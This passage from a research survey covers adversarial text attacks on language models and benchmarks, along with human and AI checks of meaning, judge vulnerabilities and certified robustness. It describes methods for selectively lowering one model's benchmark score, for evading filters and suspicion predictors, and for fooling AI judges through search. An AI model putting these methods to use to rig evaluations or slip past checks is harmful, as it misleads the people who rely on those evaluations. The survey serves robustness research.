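They ran seven attack methods on instructions for 13 datasets. To compare accuracy with translation scores and other measures, they used the performance drop rate:

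performance drop rate = 1 − (attacked score / clean score)

If an attack makes 20 of 80 correct answers wrong and corrects 10 wrong ones, the drop rate is 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%, while the attack success rate is 20/80, or 25%. In general, if c answers were correct before the attack, and the attack makes b of them wrong and corrects r others, the drop rate is (b − r)/c and the success rate is b/c, so the drop rate can be low even when many answers change.

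The drop rate can't go above 100%, but it can go far below zero when the clean score is low, so a few large negative values can dominate an average. Zhu and colleagues took instructions that BERT-Attack had altered to fool T5 and tried them on Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The average drop rate was −139%, meaning the altered instructions multiplied Vicuna's score by 2.4 on average.

Across all models and datasets, BERT-Attack had an average drop rate of 33% and TextFooler 31%. The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, which does not match its results. The two misspelling programs averaged 21% and 17%, and irrelevant additions such as "and true is true" averaged 11% or 12%. Including three solved examples in the prompt reduced the average drop from about a third to 21%.

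The differences between models were even larger. The average drop rate was 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT, 13% for T5, and 8% for both GPT-4 and UL2, an open model from Google. But the two 8% figures came from different tests. The search programs attacked UL2 directly. Searching against GPT-4 would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues only gave it instructions that the programs had altered to fool ChatGPT. Such instructions rarely worked well against other models. Those that BERT-Attack altered to fool ChatGPT, for example, lowered T5's scores by 5% and UL2's by 8%. GPT-4's small drop may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform under a direct attack.

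### Fifteen small changes on eight benchmarks

*Brittlebench*, a survey by researchers mainly at Meta, applies changes that an ordinary user might make by accident or habit instead of searching for attacks. The October 2026 version has 15 perturbations in four groups.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted function words, merged words, split words, runs of extra spaces, spaces around punctuation |
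| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Augmentation | A persona for the model, an emotional appeal, or an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | GPT-4o changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything it likes |

Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The other two are GSM8K and HumanEval, which requires the model to write short programs.

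By default, the program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, whereas a different group, Zhu and colleagues, altered 10% of the words in their 2026 typo experiments on GPT-5.4 and other models. *perturber* (2026), which describes a shared catalog of 68 perturbations, warns that researchers keep writing their own versions of the same change, which makes their results hard to compare.

To check that the questions still had the same answers, the Meta team looked at the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. They used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 altered questions with the originals, and it flagged five (0.2%) as having lost crucial information. Splitting "greater than", for instance, can obscure a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous. Three experts judged a smaller sample, and their judgments matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

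This is a better check than most attack studies make, but the judges saw the original beside the altered text, and a garbled sentence seems clear to a reader who already knows what it was supposed to say. A stricter test would be to give people only the altered question and see whether they could still answer it. The check also left out GSM8K and HumanEval.

The next table gives clean accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests and the points lost to each group of changes. The prompts contained no solved examples.

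| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
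| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.0 |

Each loss is the worst in its group. The word-level group contains six losses and the others contain three, which by itself tends to make word-level changes look more harmful. The individual losses for the two commercial models are more informative.

| Word-level change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
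|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| Deleted function words | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| Merged words | 1.92 | 3.78 |
| Split words | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| Average | 3.22 | 5.53 |

Claude's headline figure of 6.49 points comes from extra spaces and GPT-5's 9.32 from typos, so the two figures measure the effects of different perturbations. Both are also imprecise, since the plausible range was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5 when the Meta team recalculated them with random resamples of the six benchmarks.

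All twelve changes other than padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even spaces around punctuation, which barely affected Claude. The three kinds of padding each left GPT-5 within a point of its clean score. Twelve such different changes are unlikely to do such similar amounts of harm by coincidence, so the drops may share a cause that has little to do with the changes themselves, such as a difference in how the runs were set up. If so, the typos themselves lowered GPT-5's score by about 5 or 6 points, not much more than they lowered Claude's.

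The paper's abstract reports that performance fell by as much as 21%. That figure refers to Llama 3.1 8B, whose score dropped by 21.61 points, half of its clean score, when quotation marks were added.

Combining changes did more damage. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points, and a pair's effect could depend on the order in which the changes were applied. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy overall but barely protected it from typos, deleted words and extra spaces, with its average loss falling from 2.79 points to 2.38.

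### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

A model can keep the same accuracy while changing many of its answers. To capture this, *Brittlebench* splits the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is large when the model gets some questions right in nearly every version and others wrong in nearly every version, so it measures difficulty. The second term is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

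An invented example has four questions in four versions:

| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Persona | Share correct, p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| B | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Half of all the answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column averages 0.094, which is the part due to the prompt, and the remaining 0.156 is due to difficulty. The brittleness score is therefore 0.094/0.25, or 37.5%. Accuracy is still exactly 50% in every version, including the one with typos, which made one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right.

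A model unaffected by typos could produce the same table if it answered questions B and C partly at random. Each version ran only once, so the calculation counts any such randomness as sensitivity to the prompt. The paper therefore presents its scores as upper limits. Claude ran at temperature zero, which removes most but not necessarily all of the randomness.

By this measure, prompt changes accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They accounted for more than half on MMLU and GPQA and less on the other four tests. The Meta team suggests that many models now know the material in MMLU and GPQA about equally well, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing would produce the same pattern, though, because a model that doesn't know an answer may pick a different letter each time the prompt changes. Guessing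 seems at least as likely an explanation for GPQA, whose science questions are very hard.

The survey also reports that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This covers only the six open models, and any swap counts, even between two models with nearly equal scores. Spearman's rank correlation shows how large the changes were:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places a model moves. The value is 1 for an unchanged order and −1 for a reversed one. With six models, swapping two neighbors gives 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.82 for typos, equivalent to a few neighbors changing places. It was much lower for quotation marks (0.67) and line breaks (0.63). Rerunning the same models on the clean test might also produce some of these swaps.

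### Does formatting matter, or only the marking?

Quotation marks and line breaks disturb the rankings most, which is strange because they carry almost no meaning. An earlier study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), found even larger effects from changing only the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering around a question. In one task, a model had to say what type of stereotype a passage contained. Its accuracy was 4.3% with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% with the same labels without the colons.

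Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random prompt formats was 7.5 points. Some gaps exceeded 70 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Testing more formats could reveal higher or lower scores, so the gap across ten formats is only a lower limit. With 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B.

A format that worked better for one model often did not work better for another. If one format was worse than another for LLaMA-2-7B, it was also worse for LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of format could therefore change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time.

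An attacker would find it hard to predict which formatting changes lower accuracy. Sclar and colleagues made two small formatting changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did so in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the scores were in random order. A program that keeps improving its best attempt so far, as most of the attacks in earlier sections do, would therefore gain little. Their search method, FormatSpread, starts with each format's accuracy unknown and tests the formats that currently look best or worst on more questions.

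*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options instead of letting it write a reply. These probabilities can be misleading if the model was about to begin with a phrase such as "The correct option is". Other tests require an exact string, so they reject correct answers that are worded differently.

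Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 differently worded templates on six benchmarks. They marked the answers in the usual way and also with a second language model, which saw the correct answer and decided whether the reply matched it. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% with the usual marking, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

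Rankings became steadier too. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models.

| Benchmark | Usual marking | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On the MATH benchmark, where the usual marking program already recognizes equivalent formulas, the correlation across all seven models was 0.96 with or without a judge. This supports the argument, because marking that recognizes correct answers in any form gives stable results.

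The objection seems to explain part of the damage in *Brittlebench*, which tells the model to put a letter inside an answer tag and scores only what the tag contains. With solved examples in the prompt, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%. Random guessing would score roughly 20% to 25% on these tests, so many of Llama's replies probably contained no readable letter. The GSM8K scores look low even before any perturbation. Qwen3-32B got 65%, whereas Zhuo and colleagues measured 94% for the similar Qwen3-30B with reasoning off. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 54% to 66% when the prompt included extra material such as a persona, which is easier to explain by better formatting than by better arithmetic.

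On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", for instance, so the programs would not run, even though their logic was often intact. It is debatable whether a prompt with broken variable names specifies the same program as the original.

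Despite this objection, individual answers do change with the wording. In a check by human annotators, Hua and colleagues found that all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of questions overall but only 52% of those from GPQA. The averages were steady because the answers that became wrong were largely offset by others that became right, as in the invented table above. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several other studies with the same pattern. These figures don't require frequent changes, however. If each template had a 3% chance of altering the verdict, 31% of questions would show at least one change among 12.

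Sclar and colleagues found a median gap between prompt formats of 7.5 points when they ranked the probabilities of the valid options, and 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, when they required an exact match. Ranking always yields a valid option, so unreadable replies inflate the effect of formatting but can't account for all of it. Nobody has tried a judge on the same models and tasks, so it is unknown whether one would remove the remaining 7.5 points.

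The evidence for the objection doesn't cover typos, because Hua and colleagues reworded templates and left the questions unchanged. The paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, its closest equivalent to those rewordings, also did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Claude's loss of about four points to typos is harder to blame on marking, since Claude handled the answer tag well when the prompt had stray spaces or line breaks at its ends.

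If a survey counts unreadable replies and wrong answers together, readers can't tell whether a perturbation impairs a model's knowledge or only its formatting. Both problems can disrupt a service, but formatting is much easier to fix.

### Lowering one competitor's score

If harmless-looking changes can reorder a leaderboard by accident, someone could also choose them to do it on purpose. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* searches for changes that do this. The table shows accuracy on its 285 MMLU questions before and after BAE attacks that were required to leave the reference models' answers correct.

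| Target | Target's accuracy | Reference models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59% → 46% | Qwen2-7B 74% → 74%, Llama-3.1-8B 69% → 71% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69% → 59% | Llama-3.2-3B 59% → 60%, Llama-3.2-1B 45% → 45% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% → 58% | Qwen2-1.5B 58% → 62% |

The attack on Mistral widened its deficit but did not change the ranking, because Mistral was already last. The other two attacks changed it. Qwen2-7B scored 16 points above a model about a fifth of its size before the attack and 4 points below it afterward. Llama-3.2-11B fell to one point, or about three questions, below the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family.

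The rule mainly kept the reference models' scores from falling. Without it, BAE lowered Mistral's score by 12 points instead of 13, but also lowered Qwen's by 6 and Llama's by 5. With the rule, some reference models improved, probably because the search kept only the versions of a question that they happened to answer correctly.

Marking may also have contributed here. The models could write only one token, and any reply that did not begin with a valid letter counted as wrong. The attacks could edit the instruction, and in one case replaced "Answer:" with "note", which could easily stop a model from replying with a letter. The gaps in the paper's main comparison are more serious. Several of the selective results with Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B as the target come only from college chemistry questions, so they are not comparable with the rest.

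These attacks used the models' internal probabilities, which a rival company would not normally have for a closed model. A second method uses only the models' answers. A language model paraphrases each question, and is then trained on the paraphrases that the target gets wrong but the other models don't, so that it writes better ones. After three rounds of training, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81% to 71%, while the other two models lost a few points at most. Raising a chosen model's score was harder. The best attempt raised it by five points but also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by sixteen.

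The ranking from such a test would be unfair even if every altered question passed a check for meaning, because the unfairness comes from the selection. AdvGLUE has a milder version of this problem, since models that share BERT's weaknesses were bound to do badly on it. A survey is harder to rig if its organizers draw the perturbations at random from a published list before they see any model's answers. The paper on selective attacks recommends independent audits and regularly refreshed questions.

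### Surveys of later models

Recent models differ in how much their scores fall on new inputs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of 684 short programs, first with the input from a public benchmark and then with ten new inputs for each program. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original inputs and about 20 points lower on the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 99% on the original inputs, but its score did not fall on the new ones.

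The new inputs change the correct answers, so they are not an input attack in the sense used here. They test whether a high score reflects a general skill or familiarity with the benchmark. Still, two leading models with identical clean scores performed differently on the new inputs, which suggests that one model's results are a poor guide to the other's.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests the newest models, 16 of its 18 having appeared after its authors finished collecting questions. It contains 315 simple questions, each with four variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout. Some variants also change the answer. The authors kept a variant only if at least one of seven earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Over those 28 attempts, a variant that every model fails 2% of the time would have a 43% chance of being kept. The test is therefore useful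 for finding weaknesses that persist from one generation of models to the next, but a low score doesn't mean a model would fail as often on randomly chosen variants.

GPT-5.4 is also newer than the models in the Meta survey, but Zhu and colleagues used only 100 questions to test how it handles typos, so small differences between models in that study could easily be due to chance.

### Ordinary mistakes and the worst case

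A survey with a fixed list and an attack that searches for each input answer different questions, even when they use the same kinds of change. Let B(x) again be the set of altered versions of a text x that the rules allow, and let C(x′) be 1 if the model answers version x′ correctly and 0 if it does not. The two approaches then estimate

ordinary accuracy = average over x of [average of C(x′) over the listed versions x′]

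worst-case accuracy = average over x of [minimum of C(x′) over all x′ in B(x)]

A model's worst-case accuracy can be far below its ordinary accuracy. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly for each of ten rewordings of a question, and the chances are independent, its ordinary accuracy is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is the chance that it gets all ten right, which is 0.9^10, or about 35%. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst wordings and about 55% with the best.

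Part of such a gap may come from randomness, as with CatAttack, so a fair control repeats the original question as many times as the attack tries new versions.

Ordinary accuracy is the better guide to everyday reliability if the listed changes resemble users' actual mistakes, because users don't choose the typos that do the most harm. An attacker looks for harmful changes and can adapt when an attempt fails, so a good score on a fixed list is nearly worthless as evidence of resistance to attack. Developers may also train their models on the listed changes, which would raise the score without making other harmful changes any harder to find. AdvGLUE's organizers kept its test items secret partly to prevent this.

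A failed search is also weak evidence, because it examines only some of the versions in B(x). The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy. GPT-4's 8% drop in the tests by Zhu and colleagues shows only that instructions built to attack another model did not make it fail very often. A weak attack can make a model look safe, as the widely different success rates of the two film-review attacks on Llama models illustrate. Adding more attacks can lower the estimate but can't show that it has reached the worst case. That requires a certificate, which covers every permitted change at once.

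## Human judgments of whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack exposes an error only if the original answer is still correct for the altered text; otherwise, the model should change its answer. Attack programs use automatic checks to exclude alterations that change the correct answer, but people who read the altered texts often disagree with those checks.

TextFooler successfully attacked a film review that praised "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". It changed "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots", and a BERT classifier went from 99% positive to 59% negative. "Pompous" turns the praise into a complaint, so a person would probably call the new sentence negative too. The classifier's answer still counts as an error in the attack success rate.

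To correct a success rate for such cases, multiply it by the share of successes that left the original answer correct:

valid success rate = reported success rate × share of successes that are valid

Suppose an attack fools a model on 90 of the 100 texts that the model had classified correctly, but in 40% of those 90 the alteration also changes the correct answer. Then 36 successes are invalid and 54 remain, so the valid success rate is 54%. The attack stopped at its first success on each text, so the rate might be higher if it had kept searching for valid changes to those 36.

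### Same meaning, natural wording and going unnoticed

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to separate the conditions an altered text might have to meet. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" changes the meaning, though the line still reads naturally and a reader who doesn't know the poem would notice nothing. "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but is ungrammatical. "Am I gonna compare thee" also keeps the meaning, and people do talk that way, but a reader who expects Shakespeare will suspect that someone changed it.

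Keeping the whole meaning is also a stricter condition than keeping the correct answer. Changing "a superb film" to "a decent film" weakens the reviewer's praise, but the correct label is still "positive".

### What readers thought of TextFooler's output

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an older synonym attack that uses evolutionary search. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each of 100 successful examples. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning.

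The paper sets a rating of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In a separate test with single sentences, workers judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences to be computer-altered, compared with 19% of the originals.

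The wording of a survey question affects people's answers. Morris and colleagues warn that when people are asked whether two texts are "similar", they tend to say yes because most of the words match, even when the meaning differs.

They then ran TextFooler's search again with stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and rejected changes that the grammar checker flagged. Both similarity thresholds came from human ratings.

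| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Language inference (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

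Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word threshold. Without the threshold, success was 52.9% on the film-review sentences and between 70% and 87% on the other datasets. Morris and colleagues set the threshold by asking workers whether one word could replace another "in general", without showing them a sentence. It therefore also blocks swaps that would be fine in a particular sentence, so people might have accepted some of the lost successes.

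The attacks that remained under the strict limits are good evidence of a weakness. In one, a review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" switched the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

Loose limits had also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same limits, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, but it needed over 40 times as many queries.

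### Whether the correct answer changed

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants first labeled each text positive or negative without seeing the original. Their labels matched the dataset's for 88.8% of unaltered texts and 71.9% of altered ones. The table shows four of the attacks, including a faster version of GeneticAttack. The meaning ratings run from 1 to 4.

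| Text | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| GeneticAttack | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% |

Readers found BAE's altered reviews less suspicious than TextFooler's, but their judgments of whether BAE's reviews were favorable matched the original labels only slightly more often than random guessing would. Most readers thought TextFooler's reviews looked wrong, though they could usually still tell whether a review was favorable.

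If 85.9% of TextFooler's successes on film-review sentences are valid, its success rate falls from 86.6% to about 74%. The strict limits reduced the rate to 10.6%. The 74% is much higher mainly because it requires only that the label still fits, while the 10.6% requires nearly identical meaning and clean grammar. The 74% is rough because the two studies attacked different classifiers, but it comes closer to measuring how often the classifier was wrong.

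One of the survey's results is probably a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of altered texts with grammar errors (45%) than of those without (73%). Participants answered whether the text respects grammar rules, so "no" meant it had errors, and the analysis may have reversed the answers. This would also explain why participants appeared to find fewer errors in heavily altered texts while a grammar checker found more.

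The annotators of AdvGLUE, the fixed benchmark of attacked texts, were stricter. The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the candidates changed the meaning or misled people, but automatic filters removed most of these. For word-level attacks, the filters removed 77% to 85% of the candidates, depending on the task. Annotators then rejected 54% to 71% of the rest, or 10% to 14% of all word-level candidates.

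Five people labeled each remaining text. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of them agreed on a label and it matched the original label. Between a third and a half of the texts failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 18% to 31% failed because they agreed on a different label.

Some rejections came from annotator error rather than from the attacks. Individual annotators were correct on about 89% of unaltered film-review sentences and 80% of unaltered MNLI items. If their mistakes were independent, the four-out-of-five rule would reject about 9% of those sentences and 25% of those MNLI items.

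On film-review sentences, annotators rejected 63% of the TextFooler candidates they saw, far more than the survey's 85.9% would suggest. The filters may explain part of the gap, because these candidates had already fooled three models, and a change that really reverses the sentiment will reliably fool them.

Annotators rejected only 22% of TextBugger's misspelled candidates. This gives some support for skipping the human check in studies that alter only spelling and punctuation, such as *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which assumes that the original labels still apply.

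### How suspicious the text looks

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a computer had altered a text with a five-point scale. A score of 1 means the reader is very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer changed it, and 5 means the reader is very confident that a computer changed it. Experienced Mechanical Turk workers scored 3,015 film-review sentences, a fifth of them unaltered.

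Workers gave the unaltered sentences an average suspicion rating of 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. GeneticAttack (2.23) and TextFooler (2.24) aroused the least suspicion, followed by an attack that adds typos (2.55) and BAE (2.68). Workers gave a 4 or 5 to only 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals.

Texts altered by TextFooler looked more suspicious than those altered by BAE in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, but less suspicious here. The survey deliberately included texts with up to 40% of the words changed, and suspicion rose with the number of changes, so the difference may come from how each team picked its examples.

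Workers also disagreed. Three workers scored each of 315 sentences, and all three agreed on 43. On average, a score was 0.61 points from the median for its sentence. If workers had picked scores at random, in the same overall proportions, the average distance would have been about 0.70. The scores can therefore show that one attack looks more suspicious than another, but they are weak evidence about any single sentence.

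Tonni and colleagues also built an automatic predictor. It averages the outputs of a BERT model that reads the sentence and a second model that uses 322 numerical features, including the share of words changed, the number of grammar errors and a suspicion score from GPT-4. The predictor's output correlated with the workers' median scores at 0.515, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation (0.515² ≈ 0.27).

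The suspicion predictor was accurate enough to help an attacker. When TextFooler had to keep predicted suspicion below 2.5, most workers judged the new version more human in 18 of 23 pairs. The sample was small, and Tonni and colleagues chose sentences that the predictor had rated as suspicious and that the search could improve.

Most of this evidence comes from short reviews, and changes may be harder to find in long documents. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studies altered research papers submitted for AI-assisted peer review, found that readers had trouble locating synonym swaps even after being told that someone had tampered with the paper.

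### When the attacker has no reader to fool

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) objects that real attackers often don't care whether their text looks natural. Someone who posts abuse wants it to get past the filter and still offend, and text with garbled spelling can do both. Morris and colleagues give the similar example of a pirated PDF whose readers know the uploader has altered it and don't mind.

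The objection is right about natural wording and going unnoticed, but the abuse still has to be abusive.

| Threat | What must survive the change | Natural wording needed? | Must it go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse that evades a filter | The offensive message | No | No |
| Phishing email that evades a filter | The false request | Yes | Yes, by the recipient |
| Web page that makes an assistant answer wrongly | The correct answer to the user's question | Only if someone checks the page | Only if someone checks the page |
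| Altered benchmark questions | The correct answers | Usually | Yes, by auditors |
| Text that wastes computation | Nothing, if the attacker sends it directly | No | No |

Strange wording can undermine an attack even when no person reads the input, because software may detect it, as with the gibberish in Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents.

An attacker altering a web page could also delete the fact the user needs. The user gets a bad answer whether or not the altered text keeps its meaning, so a company counting harm should include both kinds of attack. But a deleted fact isn't evidence that the model reads badly, so a study of the model's robustness should leave deletions out.

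### Similarity scores and AI judges as substitutes

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most attack programs rely on similarity scores. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20% were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence, and 75% were synonyms of the word in another sense. Such an attack could replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it". Software identified the senses, so these shares are approximate.

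Similarity scores did not catch such errors reliably. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their antonyms, the scores from a widely used sentence encoder were about as high as when they used synonyms. Even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the score stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Many attacks accept any text that scores above a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. Sentences that share most of their words get similar vectors, even if the remaining words change the meaning.

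Stricter thresholds help preserve meaning, as the higher ratings under Morris's limits show, but they favor changes such as "recommend" to "recommends", which are often ungrammatical. The grammar checker misses many of these errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each text, the checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors. Similarity scores also don't predict how suspicious people find a text. Tonni and colleagues tried 11 measures, and their correlations with human suspicion ranged from −0.14 to 0.02.

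AI judges agree with people much better. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 85% of items and chance would produce 55%, kappa is 0.67. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and an AI judge assessed whether 150 altered texts kept their meaning. Kappa was 0.68 between the judge and one person, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second person, though people often disagree on this task.

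A judge should also be tested on changes that it ought to reject. *perturber* did this with edits meant to change the content, and its judge, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted 15% of them. It accepted 74% of the word-level changes that were supposed to preserve meaning. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, so some of the 26% it rejected may be the judge's mistakes. In *Brittlebench*, an AI judge passed nearly everything, and the paper warns that kappa becomes unstable with so few failures.

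An automatic judge that agrees with people on a sample of ordinary edits may stop agreeing with them once a search program uses it as a filter. The program tries many versions and keeps those that pass, so it tends to find texts that the judge wrongly accepts. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* demonstrated this weakness in similarity checks by attacking them directly, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested AI judges against 15 attack techniques and found them vulnerable too. The lenient similarity checker in the Static Deceptor experiments is another example. People therefore need to check a sample of the search's final output, because agreement on other texts doesn't show that the judge was reliable on those the search selected.

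## Mathematical guarantees against altered inputs

Testing can't establish worst-case accuracy, because even a short text has too many altered versions to check. If an attacker can keep each word of a 20-word sentence or swap it for one of four synonyms, the sentence has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. Checking 1,000 of them per second would take about 3,000 years. The median IMDB film review has 10^31 versions under the substitution rules in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019).

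A certificate replaces the testing with a proof. For a model f, a text x and a set B(x) of allowed versions, it establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x)

Certified accuracy is the share of test items that the model answers correctly and would provably still answer correctly after any allowed change to the input. The proof methods are conservative, so they may fail on an item even when no allowed change would cause a wrong answer. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, even when the attack adapts to the model.

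### Boxes around the allowed words

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes bounds at each layer of the network that hold for all the allowed versions at once. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the allowed choices for one word have embeddings (1.0, 2.0), (1.4, 1.8) and (1.1, 2.5). The smallest box around them runs from 1.0 to 1.4 in the first number, a, and from 1.8 to 2.5 in the second, b. If the next layer computes 2a − b, its result must lie between 2 × 1.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 and 2 × 1.4 − 1.8 = 1.0.

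IBP repeats this for every calculation in the network until it has a range for each label's final score. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of allowed words can change the answer.

The ranges are wider than they need to be. The −0.5 comes from the corner (1.0, 2.5), where there is no word, and the three real words give 0, 1.0 and −0.3. To keep this slack small, Jia and colleagues trained their models to minimize

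(1 − κ) L + κ U

where L is the ordinary loss, U is IBP's upper limit on the loss for any allowed version, and κ sets the balance between them. The table compares this with ordinary training and with adding randomly altered texts to the training data. The attack is a version of GeneticAttack.

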